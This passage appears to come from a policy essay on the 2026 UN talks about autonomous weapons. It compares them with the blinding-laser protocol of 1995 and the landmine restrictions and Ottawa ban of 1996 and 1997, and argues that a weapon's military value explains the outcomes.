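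Reactions depended on what people had hoped for. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). This is defensible, since the group's task has changed from listing elements to drafting an instrument. But a state that opposes binding rules gave up very little, because it can still object in 2028. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, called the result "an empty agreement" and urged frustrated states to take the issue to another forum (Future of Life Institute, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, 2026).

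The ethical argument evidently had many supporters in November, including Pope Leo XIV, who joined the Secretary-General in asking for stricter rules, according to Euronews' *Countries to decide future of 'killer robots' at UN conference* (2026). It is much less clear that a different argument would have changed the outcome. Governments choose arguments that suit their interests, so a country with advanced drones has a reason to think existing law is sufficient, while a country that fears those drones has a reason to emphasize dignity. The United States voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on these weapons in 2023 and against the one in 2026. The later resolution demanded more, but the change also suggests that a new government can shift a country's position without any new argument about the weapons themselves.

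### Blinding lasers and landmines

Two older cases help separate the possible explanations. At their first review conference, in Vienna in the autumn of 1995, the CCW's members banned blinding lasers but failed to agree on landmines. The forum and the consensus practice were the same for both weapons, so the voting rule can't explain the difference.

The protocol on lasers bans weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Hardly anyone had suffered from such weapons, and soldiers were the most likely victims, so the case for the ban did not depend on protecting civilians. Its supporters, led by the Red Cross, argued that deliberately blinding a person for life is cruel beyond any military need. Their argument was largely ethical, although they used the legal category of unnecessary suffering, and it did not depend on how accurately a laser could hit a soldier's eyes. Its success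 shows that a moral argument can succeed in the CCW even though decisions require consensus, and that the CCW can ban a weapon before armies use it widely.

But armies gave up little by accepting the ban. They had other ways to disable an enemy, and they worried about terrorists or hostile forces turning the lasers on their own pilots. The protocol also lets them use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these lasers sometimes blind someone by accident. The United States had been developing lasers that could blind, but it changed its policy a few weeks before the conference.

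Landmines were doing far more harm, killing or injuring thousands of people a year, many of them civilians. Moral urgency alone would have led states to ban mines first, but many armies relied on them to protect borders and bases. In 1996 the CCW's members settled on restrictions that treated the danger partly as a technical fault. Anti-personnel mines outside marked and guarded areas had to destroy themselves within 30 days, with no more than 10 per cent failing to do so. A backup had to ensure that at most one in 1,000 still worked after 120 days. This reliability standard was unusually exact for a weapon, but it did not protect people who stepped on a mine before it was due to destroy itself.

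Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a complete ban outside the CCW. Their final conference could decide by a two-thirds majority, so no single government could block a treaty. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The mines and the arguments against them had changed little since 1996, so the new voting rule is a convincing explanation for why a ban became possible. States banned cluster bombs the same way in 2008.

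| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main argument for a ban | Cruelty to soldiers | Harm to civilians | Harm to civilians, and human dignity |
| Military value | Low | High for some armies | High and rising |
| How states decided | Consensus | Consensus, then a two-thirds rule among willing states | Consensus |
| Result | Ban in 1995, which the major powers joined | Restrictions in 1996, ban in 1997 without the major powers | No treaty mandate by November 2026 |

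Military value fits all three results best. It explains why the same conference treated lasers and mines differently, and why the major powers stayed out of the treaty on mines. It also explains why Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the Ottawa treaty since 2025. They fear a Russian attack and now think they need mines, even though mines are as indiscriminate as they were in 1997.

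Three cases can't prove much, and people usually judge a weapon's military value after they know what happened to it. Framing can also affect that judgement. Campaigners against mines recruited retired generals to say mines were of little use. The United States never joined the ban, yet it hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. The stigma may have contributed, or the United States may have had few occasions to need them.

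For autonomous weapons, the comparison suggests that a group of willing states could agree on a ban if they negotiated outside the CCW, as Stop Killer Robots and the Future of Life Institute want. They could do so in the General Assembly, for example, where no country has a veto. The treaty could stop its members from buying weapons that target people and make their banks and manufacturers wary of producing them. But the United States and Russia would almost certainly refuse to join. A narrower ban, covering machines that hunt people but not those that attack tanks or missiles, would be closer to the protocol on lasers and require armies to give up less. They would still have to give up far more than they did under the laser protocol, because drones that can find soldiers without a radio link are useful to any army whose enemy can jam its signals.
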